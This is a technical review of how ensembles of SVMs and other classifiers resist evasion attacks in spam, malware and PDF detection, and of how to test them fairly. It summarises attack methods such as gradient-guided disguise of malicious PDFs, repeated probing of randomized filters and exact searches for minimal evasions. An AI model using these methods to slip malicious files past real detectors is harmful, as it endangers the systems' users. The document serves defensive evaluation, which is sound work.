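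An attack planned on one member fooled one of the five on average, presumably that member. An attack on the average of the five fooled 3.4 of them. A direct search for the change that would fool as many members as possible found a single change per image that fooled 4.4 of the five on average. So an attacker was unlikely to hit a weakness shared by most of these members by accident, but could often find one by searching for it.

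Attacking the average also underestimates what a good attack can do to a vote, as the gap between 3.4 and 4.4 shows. Perdomo and Singer's strongest attack picks at random from several prepared changes, and they judged attacks by the member that best withstood them. By that standard, the attack on the average needed 60% more change to match the strongest attack, and the best single change needed 20% more.

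*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025), a study of ensembles that pick a member at random, found a similar problem with two linear classifiers as the angle θ between them varied from 0° to 180°. Following the average gradient worked better at some angles, and attacking the members one at a time at others. The best result an attack could achieve depended on whether the attacker could reach the point where the two boundaries cross. If both boundaries are equally far from the input, that point is 1/cos(θ/2) times as far away.

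Finding the best change gets harder as members are added. Each of M members can be fooled or not, so there are 2ᴹ combinations to check, about 10³⁰ for a hundred members. Perdomo and Singer proved that the problem is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if some allowed change fools every member, ordinary gradient descent on a suitable loss will find it, so the difficulty protects an ensemble only when its members do not all share a weakness.

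An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the decisions faces a different obstacle, the number of attempts. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 how to work out a linear classifier from a limited number of such queries. An average of linear members is also linear, so the same attack works on it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to any classifier for which either the accepted or the flagged inputs form a convex set, one without dents or holes. The number of queries needed to find an evasion with close to the smallest possible change grows only polynomially with the number of features, at least when the size of a change is measured by adding up the changes to each feature.

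With linear members, both the OR rule and the AND rule meet this condition. Under the OR rule, the accepted inputs are those on the legitimate side of every boundary, and under the AND rule, the flagged inputs are those on the malicious side of every boundary. Each of these sets is convex because the boundaries are flat. A majority vote of three or more members usually does not meet the condition.

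That result applies to features that can take any value. For features that are only present or absent, Stevens and Lowd (2013) proved in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* that an attacker may need exponentially many queries in the worst case. But when the members use separate features, attacks on single linear classifiers extend efficiently to the ensemble. Lowd, in *Research*, summarizes the work as evidence that such non-linear classifiers can be vulnerable too. Separate features keep one change from reaching several members, but they also let an attacker work out the members one at a time, a drawback that the overlap counts do not measure.

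## Does picking a member at random for each input help?

For each input, a randomized ensemble picks one member at random and uses that member's decision instead of combining all the members' outputs. Even an attacker who knows every member doesn't know which one will classify a particular email, so the probability that an attack succeeds is the probability that the ensemble picks a member that the attack fools.

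In the toy filter, deleting the first word of the five-word email evades the first member but not the second. The table shows how often the email gets through if the attacker makes the best deletions, first when the filter averages the two members and then when it picks one of them by coin toss.

| Deletions | Averaging | Random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
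| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Picking a member at random means an attacker needs more changes to be sure of evading the filter, but fewer to evade it some of the time. A spammer who sends a million messages may be satisfied if one deletion per message gets half of them through. Someone who needs only one email to arrive can send three copies, which gives an 87.5% chance that at least one gets through if the filter picks again each time and each copy has a 50% chance.

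Picking a member at random blocks more attacks than a majority vote only when the attacker's change fools most of the members. If a change fools 30% of them, a vote always blocks it, while a random pick lets it through 30% of the time. If it fools 70%, the vote always lets it through, but a random pick still blocks it 30% of the time. Perdomo and Singer's best single changes fooled 4.4 of five linear SVMs on average, so a random pick would have blocked only 12% of those attacks.

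### The argument from game theory

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case for randomizing in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They describe a game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker can move each input a limited distance, with a small penalty either for every input moved or for the distance. They proved that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best replies to each other. The best attack moves inputs near the boundary across it. The defender's best reply is to reverse the decisions where those inputs land, and the attacker's best reply to that is a different attack.

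Their next theorem uses this to construct a defence. It pairs any fixed classifier with a second one that is the best reply to the best attack on the first. Choosing between them at random for each input, with the first used most of the time, gives a lower worst-case risk, after the attacker's penalty, than using the first alone. In their illustration, an attacker can succeed on 8 points against the original classifier. Moving the boundary to resist the attack reduces this to 7. Randomizing gives an expected 6.5, because six of the old attacks work only half the time, two still always work, and three new ones work half the time.

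The theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) studies the game in which both sides can randomize. A bigger limitation for SVM ensembles is that the second classifier must be built to reverse the first one's decisions in a strip along the first one's boundary, and a linear SVM cannot do this to another SVM. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a random pick from a set of bagged SVMs is harder to evade than their average.

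Pinot and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. They trained one network on attacked images (adversarial training) and a second on images that fool the first. Under attack, the mixture, which picks one of the two networks at random for each image, classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Without an attack, it did slightly worse, at 80% compared with 83%.

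### An attack that the usual test misses

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack behind such figures is too weak. It follows the gradient of the expected loss, averaged over the members. For a malicious input and linear members, the direction that raises this loss is

−(α₁λ₁w₁ + … + α_Mλ_Mw_M),

where αᵢ is the chance of picking member i, wᵢ is its weight vector and λᵢ is a factor between 0 and 1. Each step is therefore an attack on some single linear classifier that may not be in the ensemble at all. They proved that this attack can fail to find a successful change even when one exists.

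Suppose, for example, that two linear members have boundaries at a right angle, an input lies at distance 1 from each boundary, and the attacker can move it by 1.2. Moving it in the average of the directions towards the two boundaries brings it 1.2/√2, or about 0.85, closer to each, so it evades neither member. Moving it straight towards one boundary evades that member, so the attack succeeds whenever that member is picked, which is half the time.

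| Attacker's budget | Random pick, average direction | Random pick, best attack | Averaged scores, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who used the usual test with a budget of 1.2 would conclude that the randomized pair was completely secure. The last column is at least as important for a designer. Averaging the same two members blocks every change shorter than 1.41, so in this case averaging is never worse than random picking and is sometimes much better. If the boundaries lie at distances 1 and 2, random picking does worse than averaging for budgets between 1 and 2.12 and better only for budgets between 2.12 and 2.24.

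An attacker who deletes words can make the same mistake. Suppose two members use separate sets of words, all with equal weights, and evading either member takes three deletions. An attacker who can delete four words and chooses them using the members' average may delete two from each set and evade neither member, although deleting three from one set would have evaded that member.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble picks most often. At each step it adjusts the current change towards the shortest route across that member's boundary, and keeps the result only if the ensemble becomes less likely to classify the input correctly. When the members are all linear and all classify the original input correctly, ARC always finds a successful change within the size limit if one exists, though not necessarily the best one.

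They then attacked pairs of neural networks trained by Pinot and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, a single adversarially trained network with the ResNet-20 design classified 45.7% of attacked images correctly. The randomized pair scored 61.1% under the old attack but only 40.7% under ARC. The pair did worse than the single network in all ten combinations of network design and distance measure tested on CIFAR-10. Under ARC, the best policy for the ResNet-20 pair was to use the adversarially trained network every time. Giving the old attack ten random restarts, which should make it stronger, raised the pair's score to 63.0%, which is good evidence that the attack was optimizing the wrong objective.

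The proofs cover linear SVMs directly, so a good result for a randomized SVM ensemble is weak evidence of robustness if the attacker only followed the average gradient. The accuracy figures come from pairs of very unequal networks, so they don't apply to SVMs or show that a randomized SVM ensemble is easier to evade than a single SVM.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found that ARC can miss a change that fools two linear members together when few such changes lie within the budget. Neither approach was better at every angle in their experiment, because following the average works when the members' weaknesses are aligned and taking the members one by one works when they are not.

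Their lattice climber attack combines the two. It builds a group of fooled members, adding a new one only if a single change can fool it and those already in the group. To check this for a malicious input, it minimizes the sum of max(gᵢ(x'), 0) over all these members, where gᵢ is member i's score and x' is the changed input. For linear members, this sum has no false minimum where the search could get stuck. In the right-angle example, the attack fools one member with a budget of 1.2 and both with a budget of 1.5, which is the best possible in each case. With more members, the result can depend on the order in which the attack tries them.

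Earlier randomized defences also give reason for caution. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues recall two that researchers later broke. One had won a 2017 competition by transforming inputs at random, and the other had shown impressive results on a large image collection.

### When a random pair beats its better member

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when randomizing over two classifiers helps against an attacker with full knowledge. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier fail. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. Randomizing beats the better classifier if and only if

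P > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best policy is then to pick each member with probability one half, which gives a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. Otherwise the defender should always use the better member. An uneven split such as 90/10 can at most tie with the better of these two policies.

For example, if an attacker can fool each of two spam filters on 60% of spam and P is 20%, choosing between them by coin toss lowers the risk to 50%. If one filter's risk is 60% and the other's is 40%, the coin toss brings no benefit at the same P. The condition also explains the ResNet-20 result. An attacker could fool the first network on about 54% of images and, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the second on all of them. Mixing would have helped only if, on more than 46% of images, an attacker could fool each network separately but not both with the same attack.

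Similar SVMs will rarely meet the condition by much. If an input lies at distance 1 from two linear boundaries, it counts towards P only when the attacker's budget is at least 1 but too small to reach the point where the boundaries cross. That range is 1 to 1.03 for the strongly regularized digit SVMs, whose weight vectors were about 28° apart, and 1 to 1.32 for the weakly regularized ones, at 82°. Dbouk and Shanbhag make the same point in general terms, saying that P is usually small because attacks transfer.

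Even when a pair meets the condition, picking a member at random may be worse than averaging the two. The theorem only compares a random pick with using one member alone, and in the right-angle example the random pick does better than either member but worse than averaging. Randomizing is still useful with large neural networks because the system runs only one network per input. The 2023 paper proposes a training method that matches the robustness of other ensembles with a fraction of the computation. Randomizing saves no computation with linear SVMs, since their average is already a single weight vector.

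### Attackers who have to learn the filter

Randomizing might be more useful against attackers who do not know the members. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied an attacker who watches a filter's decisions and trains a classifier to imitate them. If the filter picks between two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and picks the first with probability p, the best imitation mispredicts the filter's decisions on a share Δ·min(p, 1 − p) of inputs. Choosing each classifier half the time maximizes this share, but only at Δ/2.

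They tried this on email from the Enron company, splitting the features between two SVMs and picking one at random. This made the filter harder to imitate when the SVMs had learned from few emails, but with more training data the two became more alike and the advantage faded. Accurate filters cannot disagree much, because if each is wrong on 5% of emails, they disagree on at most 10%. The imitation is then wrong on at most 5%.

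For targeted attacks, such as an email aimed at one company, Vorobeychik and Li conclude that the defender should always choose between the two classifiers by tossing a fair coin, even if one is less accurate. An attack on one classifier then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which would be at least 95% for the two filters above. This is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the filters disagree about attacks only as often as about ordinary email. They are more likely to disagree about an email that barely evades one of them. For indiscriminate attacks, which affect broad classes of input, Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier. They consider spam closer to this case.

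An attacker with labelled emails can train a surrogate without querying the filter, so picking members at random cannot corrupt the surrogate's training data. In the earlier model of noisy weights, an attacker with an ensemble surrogate needed about as much effort to evade a single machine as to evade the average of a hundred. A randomly picked member is a single machine, so if the model is roughly right, random picking does little to stop the limited-knowledge attackers that SVM ensembles did badly against in 2018.

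### Guessing and asking again

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) compared designs against an attacker who has no particular message to disguise and sends random inputs to find any that pass. In its example, an input has N yes-or-no features, and a legitimate input has "yes" on every feature.

| Design | Chance that a random input passes | With 10 features |
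|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 1/2 | 50% |
| Feature-bagged members, majority vote | about 1/2 | 38% |
| Feature-bagged members, random pick | 1/2^(N/2) | 3.1% |
| Every feature must be "yes" | 1/2^N | 0.1% |

The comparison that makes random picking look far safer than voting is uneven, because it uses a stricter rule for the random pick. A randomly picked member accepts an input only if all N/2 of its features are "yes", while the vote accepts an input if most features overall are "yes". If strict members on all possible sets of five features voted, a random input would pass between 0.1% and 1.1% of the time, depending on how the filter treats ties. If each randomly picked member instead accepted a majority of its five features, a random input would pass half the time. Random picking by itself adds no protection against blind guesses, because the chance of passing is the average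 of the members' chances.

Sethi and colleagues also tested an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each using half of the features. The ensemble accepted an input with a probability equal to the share of members that accepted it, which amounts to picking one member at random. The attacker sent probes, kept those that passed and generated new inputs from them. Across five tasks, including phishing pages and mouse movements, randomizing reduced the attack's success by 22.9% on average. The attacker then sent every exploratory probe five times and kept only those that passed every time. This raised success by 16.7%, to within about 5% of the rate against an ordinary voting ensemble.

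Submitting the same input repeatedly works because the attacker can gradually estimate what share of the members accept it. When the filter picks a new member at random each time, an input that half of them accept passes five times in a row only 3% of the time, while one that 95% accept does so 77% of the time. With a fixed vote, the attacker learns only the majority's decision, however many times they submit the input.

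The defence that Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues proposed in 2026 aims mainly to increase the number of queries an attacker needs. It gives a feature a high score if shuffling it harms the original classifier a lot and adding small random noise to it does little harm. It then builds members on sets of high-scoring features and picks several members at random for each input. The attack in their threat model searches for the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. Random picks can disrupt this search badly, since one misleading result sends it into the wrong half. Repeating each query and taking the most common result would undo much of the disruption. If 80% of possible picks flag an input, a single result matches the majority 80% of the time, and the most common of five results matches it 94% of the time. This takes up to five times as many queries, which may matter if the filter limits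 them.

A defender can also make the random picks in advance and take a fixed majority vote over them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough picks, the vote has with high probability an adversarial loss closely related to that of the randomized classifier. The number of picks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. The paper mainly applies this result to classifiers that add noise to their inputs.

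If an ensemble's members are already fixed, an attack that defeats their vote fools at least half of them, so it would also succeed at least half the time against a member picked at random. Replacing a random pick with a vote can therefore at most double a fully informed attacker's success rate. It can also reduce that rate to zero, if no allowed change fools at least half of the members.

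## Can disagreement among members expose an attack?

Three deletions get the five-word email past the average of the toy filter's two members, but the second member still scores it +1. If the filter also compared the members' separate results, it could hold the email for review because they disagree.

*When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) uses disagreement among members to detect attacks, and its experiment is the strongest evidence in favour of SVM ensembles. An ensemble of 100 SVMs flagged more than 90% of the attacks that had fooled a single SVM, but only when each member used about a tenth of the features. The attacker had also planned the attacks against a single SVM rather than a copy of the ensemble.

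### Measuring agreement

Let v be the share of members that vote "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou define the ensemble's mutual agreement as

A = 2|v − 0.5|.

A is 1 when all members agree and 0 when they split evenly. It is the share of votes left after opposing votes cancel. With 80 votes against 20, 60 of the 100 remain, so A is 0.6.

When A falls below a threshold, the ensemble returns "uncertain" instead of a verdict. Smutz and Stavrou mostly used a threshold of 0.5, which makes a file uncertain if between 25% and 75% of the members classify it as malicious. They expect the members' votes to agree on files that resemble the training examples and to differ on files that don't. A disguised malicious file often resembles neither the benign examples nor the malicious ones, so the members should disagree about it.

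If an operator investigates uncertain files as well as malicious ones, this effectively lowers the share of votes needed for an alarm from 50% to 25%. An attacker then has to fool three quarters of the members instead of half, which is at least as hard. The lower threshold also raises alarms on more harmless files, as blocking on any single flag did in the toy filter.

### One hundred SVMs against disguised PDF files

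The attacks came from Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. They targeted PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that uses 202 features of a file's structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects. The attack software adds decoy markers to an unused part of the file, which PDFrate counts but an ordinary PDF reader ignores. Šrndić and Laskov knew 135 of the features and could influence 68.

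In the two scenarios that matter most here, the attacker trained a single SVM as the surrogate. The attack, GD-KDE, follows the SVM's gradient to lower a file's score while also moving the file towards regions where benign files are estimated to be common. In one scenario the attacker knew only the features and collected other training files, and in the other the attacker also had PDFrate's training data. Smutz and Stavrou reproduced both attacks on 100 malicious files, and a single SVM gave the disguised files an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious.

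An ensemble of 100 SVMs then voted on each file. The first table shows the results when every member used all the features but only part of the training data. An attack counts as caught if the ensemble labels it malicious or uncertain, while a benign file counts as correctly classified only if the ensemble labels it benign.

| Correct results out of 100 | 12.5% of examples | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
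| Undisguised malicious files | 86 | 87 | 92 | 98 |
| Honest files | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks, features known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks, features and training data known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Varying the training examples did nothing against the attacks. The members in the last column should all be identical, so that ensemble is in effect a single SVM. Smutz and Stavrou were surprised that the full training set always worked best, and suggest that their training files may not have been diverse enough. Bagging had helped linear SVMs in the 2010 spam experiments, but the attacker there could make only a fixed number of changes and so had less room than one who can alter 68 features.

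The second table shows what happened when every member learned from all the examples but used only a random share of the features.

| Correct results out of 100 | 5% of features | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised malicious files | 100 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Honest files | 2 | 41 | 93 | 94 |
| Attacks, features known | 100 | 100 | 99 | 5 |
| Attacks, features and training data known | 99 | 100 | 92 | 1 |

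When each member used 10% of the features, the ensemble caught nearly every attack, but at 12.5% it caught almost none. Results for honest files were nearly the same at both settings, so the ensemble did not catch more attacks at 10% merely by flagging more files of every kind. At 5%, it misclassified almost every honest file or left it uncertain.

Smutz and Stavrou also break down the votes for a tuned version, which apparently used 10% of the features.

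| Files | Benign (up to 25% of votes) | Uncertain (25–50%) | Uncertain (50–75%) | Malicious (75% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised malicious | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 |
| Honest | 93 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks, features known | 3 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks, features and training data known | 8 | 91 | 1 | 0 |

Only 3% and 8% of the attacks passed as benign. An ordinary majority vote would have let through 199 of the 200 attacks, because each of those received less than half of the votes for "malicious". The uncertain range and the small share of features together provided the protection.

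The experiment probably makes the ensemble look more effective than it would be in practice. In an earlier report, *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (2015), Smutz and Stavrou call the tuned version "optimal", and they seem to have chosen its share of features after seeing how each share performed against these same attacks. A defender has to choose the share before the attack arrives, and only one of the four shares in the table worked for both attacks and benign files.

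The comparison with a single SVM is also uneven. The tuned ensemble left 7 of 100 benign files uncertain, while the ensemble that amounted to a single SVM classified all 100 correctly. A fair test would lower the single SVM's threshold until it also flagged 7 benign files. Given the average probability of 8.9%, many attacks might still evade it, but the average alone doesn't show how many would.

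### Why a few more features make such a difference

Smutz and Stavrou suggest that an attacker can evade one SVM by imitating honest files on some of its features, but needs a more complete imitation to evade many SVMs that each use few features. By the earlier overlap count, 68 random changes reach more than 99% of members even if each member uses only a tenth of the features, so the added difficulty can't come from the attack failing to reach most members. Members differ in how many incriminating features they have left.

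An invented example shows how this could produce such a sudden change. Suppose that 40% of a disguised file's features look malicious, compared with 30% for an unusual honest file. All features have equal weight, and a member flags a file if most of the features it uses look malicious. An SVM that uses every feature accepts both files, but a member that uses only a few may happen to get mostly malicious-looking ones and flag either file.

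| Features per member | Members flagging the disguised file | Members flagging the honest file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 17.4% | 2.6% |

With one feature per member, both files end up in the uncertain range. With five or nine, only the disguised file does. With eleven, the disguised file drops just below 25% and passes as benign. The members' votes changed very little between nine and eleven features, but enough to change the verdict from uncertain to benign. GD-KDE pulls its files towards the same kinds of benign file, so many of them probably get similar shares of the vote and cross the 25% threshold at about the same point.

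Raising each member's share of the features from 10% to 12.5% in the real experiment likewise added only about three to five features per member. As members get more features, their outputs approach those of a single SVM that uses all of them, and the disagreement that would expose the attack disappears.

### Does this contradict the 2018 finding?

The 2018 study's results are compatible with Smutz and Stavrou's because the experiments tested different attackers and ensembles. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* nevertheless presents the 2018 study as an objection to Smutz and Stavrou's advice.

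Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a surrogate ensemble built like the target. Smutz and Stavrou's attacker had only a single SVM as a surrogate, which is probably a worse guide to an ensemble, given the earlier model of noisy weights.

The 2018 ensembles also gave each member half of the features, a share that Zhang and colleagues chose for accuracy. In the PDF experiment, the benefit had already disappeared when each member received 12.5% of the features, so there is no reason to expect it at 50%. The 2018 ensembles had no "uncertain" outcome either, and without one Smutz and Stavrou's ensemble would have stopped only one of the 200 attacks.

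Neither study tested an attacker who copies an ensemble whose members each use 10% of the features, then keeps changing the attack sample until fewer than a quarter of the copy's members flag it. Smutz and Stavrou argue that an attack like GD-KDE is infeasible against such an ensemble because the ensemble has no single predictable boundary. This seems too strong, because the mean of the members' scores still has a gradient, and the 2018 attacker followed it even when the target used voting.

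The closest evidence comes from PDFrate, a random forest of 1,000 trees. Šrndić and Laskov's software also has a simpler attack that imitates various benign files and keeps the version that the surrogate scores as least suspicious. The surrogate was a random forest if the attacker knew the type of classifier, and an SVM otherwise.

| What the attacker knew besides the features | Passed as benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
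|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Type of classifier | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Training data | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Both | 33 | 67 | 0 |

An attacker who could copy the forest using its own training data succeeded a third of the time, but only 7% of the time when the copy was trained on other data. Looking for disagreement among members can therefore still work against the second kind of copy. Whether this holds for SVMs is an open question, since averaging makes their weights easy to estimate.

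### Attackers who aim for agreement

An attacker who knows about the uncertain range can try to make the members agree on the wrong answer. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on an ensemble of neural networks for handwritten digits. One network chose among all the digits and the others specialized in subsets, on the theory that no attack could fool them all at once. With full knowledge of the networks, He and colleagues found a small change to every image they attacked that made all the relevant networks vote for the same wrong digit. The changes were 81% larger than those needed against a single network, but still small.

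Other work is more encouraging. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) reports that attackers with full knowledge succeeded considerably less often against an ensemble of specialists than against one network or an ordinary ensemble. In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017), an ensemble of networks trained to disagree about inputs unlike the training data detected 68% of the altered images that one strong attack produced. Together, these studies suggest that checking for disagreement makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it, though none of them tested SVMs.

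Members can also agree on a wrong answer when the attacker isn't trying to make them agree. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, tested ensembles of ten neural networks that detect Android malware. The ten networks used the same features and differed mainly in their random starting weights. The attacker used one surrogate network with those features to plan changes to 1,100 malicious apps. The ensemble accepted every altered app with almost no uncertainty, much as the SVMs did when they differed only in their training examples. An ensemble that instead used the sequence of instructions in each app's code still caught 91% of the altered apps.

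Disagreement among members doesn't help when the features don't capture the attack. In another attack on PDFrate, the attacker hid a complete malicious PDF in a compressed part of a benign one. PDFrate does not decompress that part, so none of its trees had evidence of the hidden file. Of 100 such files, PDFrate classified 93 as benign when it was trained on a public set of 10,000 files, and 81 when it was trained on a private set of more than 100,000.

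### What an uncertain verdict costs

In their slides, Smutz and Stavrou say that finding out whether an uncertain file is malicious takes a separate detector, which may need more resources. The amount of extra work depends on how many ordinary files are uncertain. To measure this, they ran PDFrate on 100,000 PDF files from a real network's web and email traffic. The table shows the results with the private training set. The attacks in it were made by someone who knew the type of classifier but not its training data.

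| Agreement required for a verdict | Honest files left uncertain | Attacks passed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84 |
| 30% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 50% | 0.46% | 7 |
| 80% | 1.27% | 0 |

At the usual threshold of 50%, PDFrate classified 455 files as uncertain. All of them were benign, because PDFrate confidently identified all 273 malicious files in the traffic. Reviewing the uncertain files that day would therefore have helped only if someone had sent a disguised malicious file. With the smaller public training set, 1,630 files were uncertain, and 19 of them were malicious.

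The SVM ensemble would create far more work for the reviewers. If it left 7% of honest files uncertain on the same traffic, they would have about 7,000 files to check. The 7% comes from only 100 honest files, so the true rate could be quite different, but even 2% would mean about 2,000 files.

Smutz and Stavrou's results on Android malware show the same drawback. They trained a random forest without one family of malware, tested it on that family, and repeated this for each of the 20 families. On average, the forest called 8% of the unfamiliar apps malicious and 75% uncertain, while a single linear SVM detected 51%. The forest flagged far more of the malware if uncertain results are counted, but on ordinary data it also flagged about 4.9% of benign apps as malicious or uncertain, compared with 1% for the SVM.

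Reviewing uncertain files improves the classifier. On a balanced set of 12,000 files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, the better-trained version of PDFrate classified 3.7% as uncertain. A majority vote would have misclassified about a third of those. Smutz and Stavrou also ran the version trained on the public set on 10,000 more files from the network and selected the 200 it classified as uncertain or malicious. Adding only these 200, correctly labelled, to the training data raised the share of benign files it confidently accepted from 98.3% to 99.8%, about as much as adding all 10,000.

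## How should a security ensemble be built and tested?

In Smutz and Stavrou's experiment, giving each SVM slightly more features removed almost all of the ensemble's protection. A designer could hardly have predicted this, so anyone who wants an ensemble for its security has to attack it before relying on it, and attack a single SVM in the same way to see whether the extra members help.

### A fair comparison

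The designer should compare the ensemble with a single SVM trained on the same data and features, with both thresholds set to give the same false alarm rate. The designer should also tune the single SVM as carefully as the ensemble, because the choice of C alone can make an SVM much easier or harder to evade. An average of linear classifiers has to beat the best single linear classifier the designer could have trained directly.

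The 2017 study of Android malware by Demontis and colleagues is a good model for the rest of the test. They drew 60,000 apps from the DREBIN collection, trained the detectors on half of them and reserved the other half for the attacker's surrogates. They tested on the remaining apps, about 67,000, and repeated everything ten times. They set every detector to flag 1% of harmless apps and plotted the share of malware it still caught against the number of features the attacker had changed. The curve starts at the detection rate for unaltered malware and shows how quickly that rate falls, which a single average would hide.

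They drew separate curves for attackers with different knowledge. One attacker had similar apps but no surrogate, and changed the features whose frequency differed most between malware and harmless apps. Another trained a surrogate, and a third knew the detector's true weights. They also tested an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and ran the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code. Scrambling never brought detection below 90%, so a designer who tested only scrambling would have missed large differences between the detectors.

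The tester also has to give the attacker the best available surrogate for each target, because an attack's success can depend heavily on the surrogate, as the digit experiments showed. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, found a similar dependence with detectors of network attacks. Attacks planned on an equal mixture of surrogates evaded the tree-based and mixed ensembles about 60% of the time, but neural networks less than 10% of the time. Adjusting the mixture to each target raised the average success rate above 50%. For SVMs, a tester could use single machines with several values of C and ensembles of several designs as surrogates, train each on small and large samples, and report the highest success rate for each target.

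A hundred attacks are too few to tell similar designs apart. If half of them succeed, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 attacks, it is about 3.

The designer must also choose the settings without looking at the final test. Demontis and colleagues simulated attacks on held-out training data and picked the settings that maximized

A + λS,

where A is detection without an attack and S is the average detection as the attacker changes one feature, two features, and so on up to a limit. They set λ to 0.01. Even a rise in S from 0 to 1 could then justify losing only one percentage point of ordinary detection.

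### Why one attack is not enough

A detector can look secure only because the tester chose an attack that doesn't suit it. *CARE* reports twelve attacks on detectors trained on the same network traffic. Six use gradients, and the other six need only the detector's scores or decisions, so they also work on decision trees. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Detector | Average of six gradient-free attacks | Strongest gradient-free attack | Strongest attack of any kind |
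|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 19% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Neural network ensemble | 56% | 66% | 98% |
| Tree ensemble | 71% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Mixed ensemble | 73% | 97% | 97% |

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the detectors should be compared by the last column, which shows little difference between them. The single SVM is by far the most secure on average. Five of the six gradient-free attacks evaded it less than 7% of the time, but the sixth, which uses only the detector's decisions, almost always succeeded. The attacks' budgets differed, since some limited the total change and others the change to any one feature. None of the ensembles consisted of SVMs.

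### Finding the smallest change exactly

Even a strong attack can miss a small change that would evade the ensemble. If the members are linear, a tester can rule this out by writing the attacker's problem as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the smallest change that evades the ensemble and prove that no smaller one exists.

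Take a majority vote of K linear members, with K odd, and features that are 0 or 1. For each member m, let zₘ be 0 if the attacker has to evade that member and 1 if the attacker may leave it unfooled. The smallest evasion of input x is then the solution x' of

minimize d(x, x')

subject to wᵐ·x' + bᵐ ≤ −ε + Bₘzₘ for every member m,

z₁ + … + z_K ≤ (K − 1)/2, and every x'ⱼ and zₘ is 0 or 1.

The small constant ε is needed because a score of exactly zero still counts as malicious. Bₘ is large enough that the constraint has no effect when zₘ is 1. The Hamming distance fits this form because each word that x contains adds 1 − x'ⱼ to the distance and each word it lacks adds x'ⱼ. If the attacker can only add features, the tester requires x'ⱼ ≥ xⱼ. For a filter that blocks on any single flag, every zₘ is 0. A filter that averages its models' scores needs only one constraint, on the mean score.

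For example, suppose three members vote, and each uses its own three words, all of which an email contains. Two members have a weight of 2 on each word and a constant of −3, so evading either one takes two deletions. The third has a weight of 3 on each word and a constant of −2, so evading it takes three. An attacker who tries to lower the average score deletes the third member's words first, because they have the largest weights, and then two more, for a total of five. The integer program finds an evasion with four deletions, two for each of the weaker members. A test that only followed the average would therefore overstate the number of deletions needed by a quarter.

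Kurtz (2022), in *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming*, gives a closely related program for linear SVMs that fixes the size of the change and minimizes the number of members not fooled. With 15 members and features that can take any value, a tester could check each of the 6,435 groups of eight members separately. With 100 members there are too many groups to check, so the tester has to rely on the solver's shortcuts. If the solver runs out of time, it can still report a lower bound on the number of changes evasion requires.

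*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses the same approach for ensembles of decision trees. Its program has a variable for every yes-or-no test in the trees and one for every leaf, the end point that holds a tree's output. Constraints require each tree to use exactly one leaf, which must match the answers to the tree's tests, and require the sum of the outputs to change sign.

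Kantchelian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked 100 images that every classifier had got right. On ordinary test images, linear classifiers misclassified 1.5%, compared with 0.20% for a random forest of 80 trees and 0.25% for a set of 1,000 boosted trees, each trained to correct the trees before it. Yet the two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade, whether the attack was measured by the number of changed pixels, the total change, the Euclidean distance or the largest change to one pixel.

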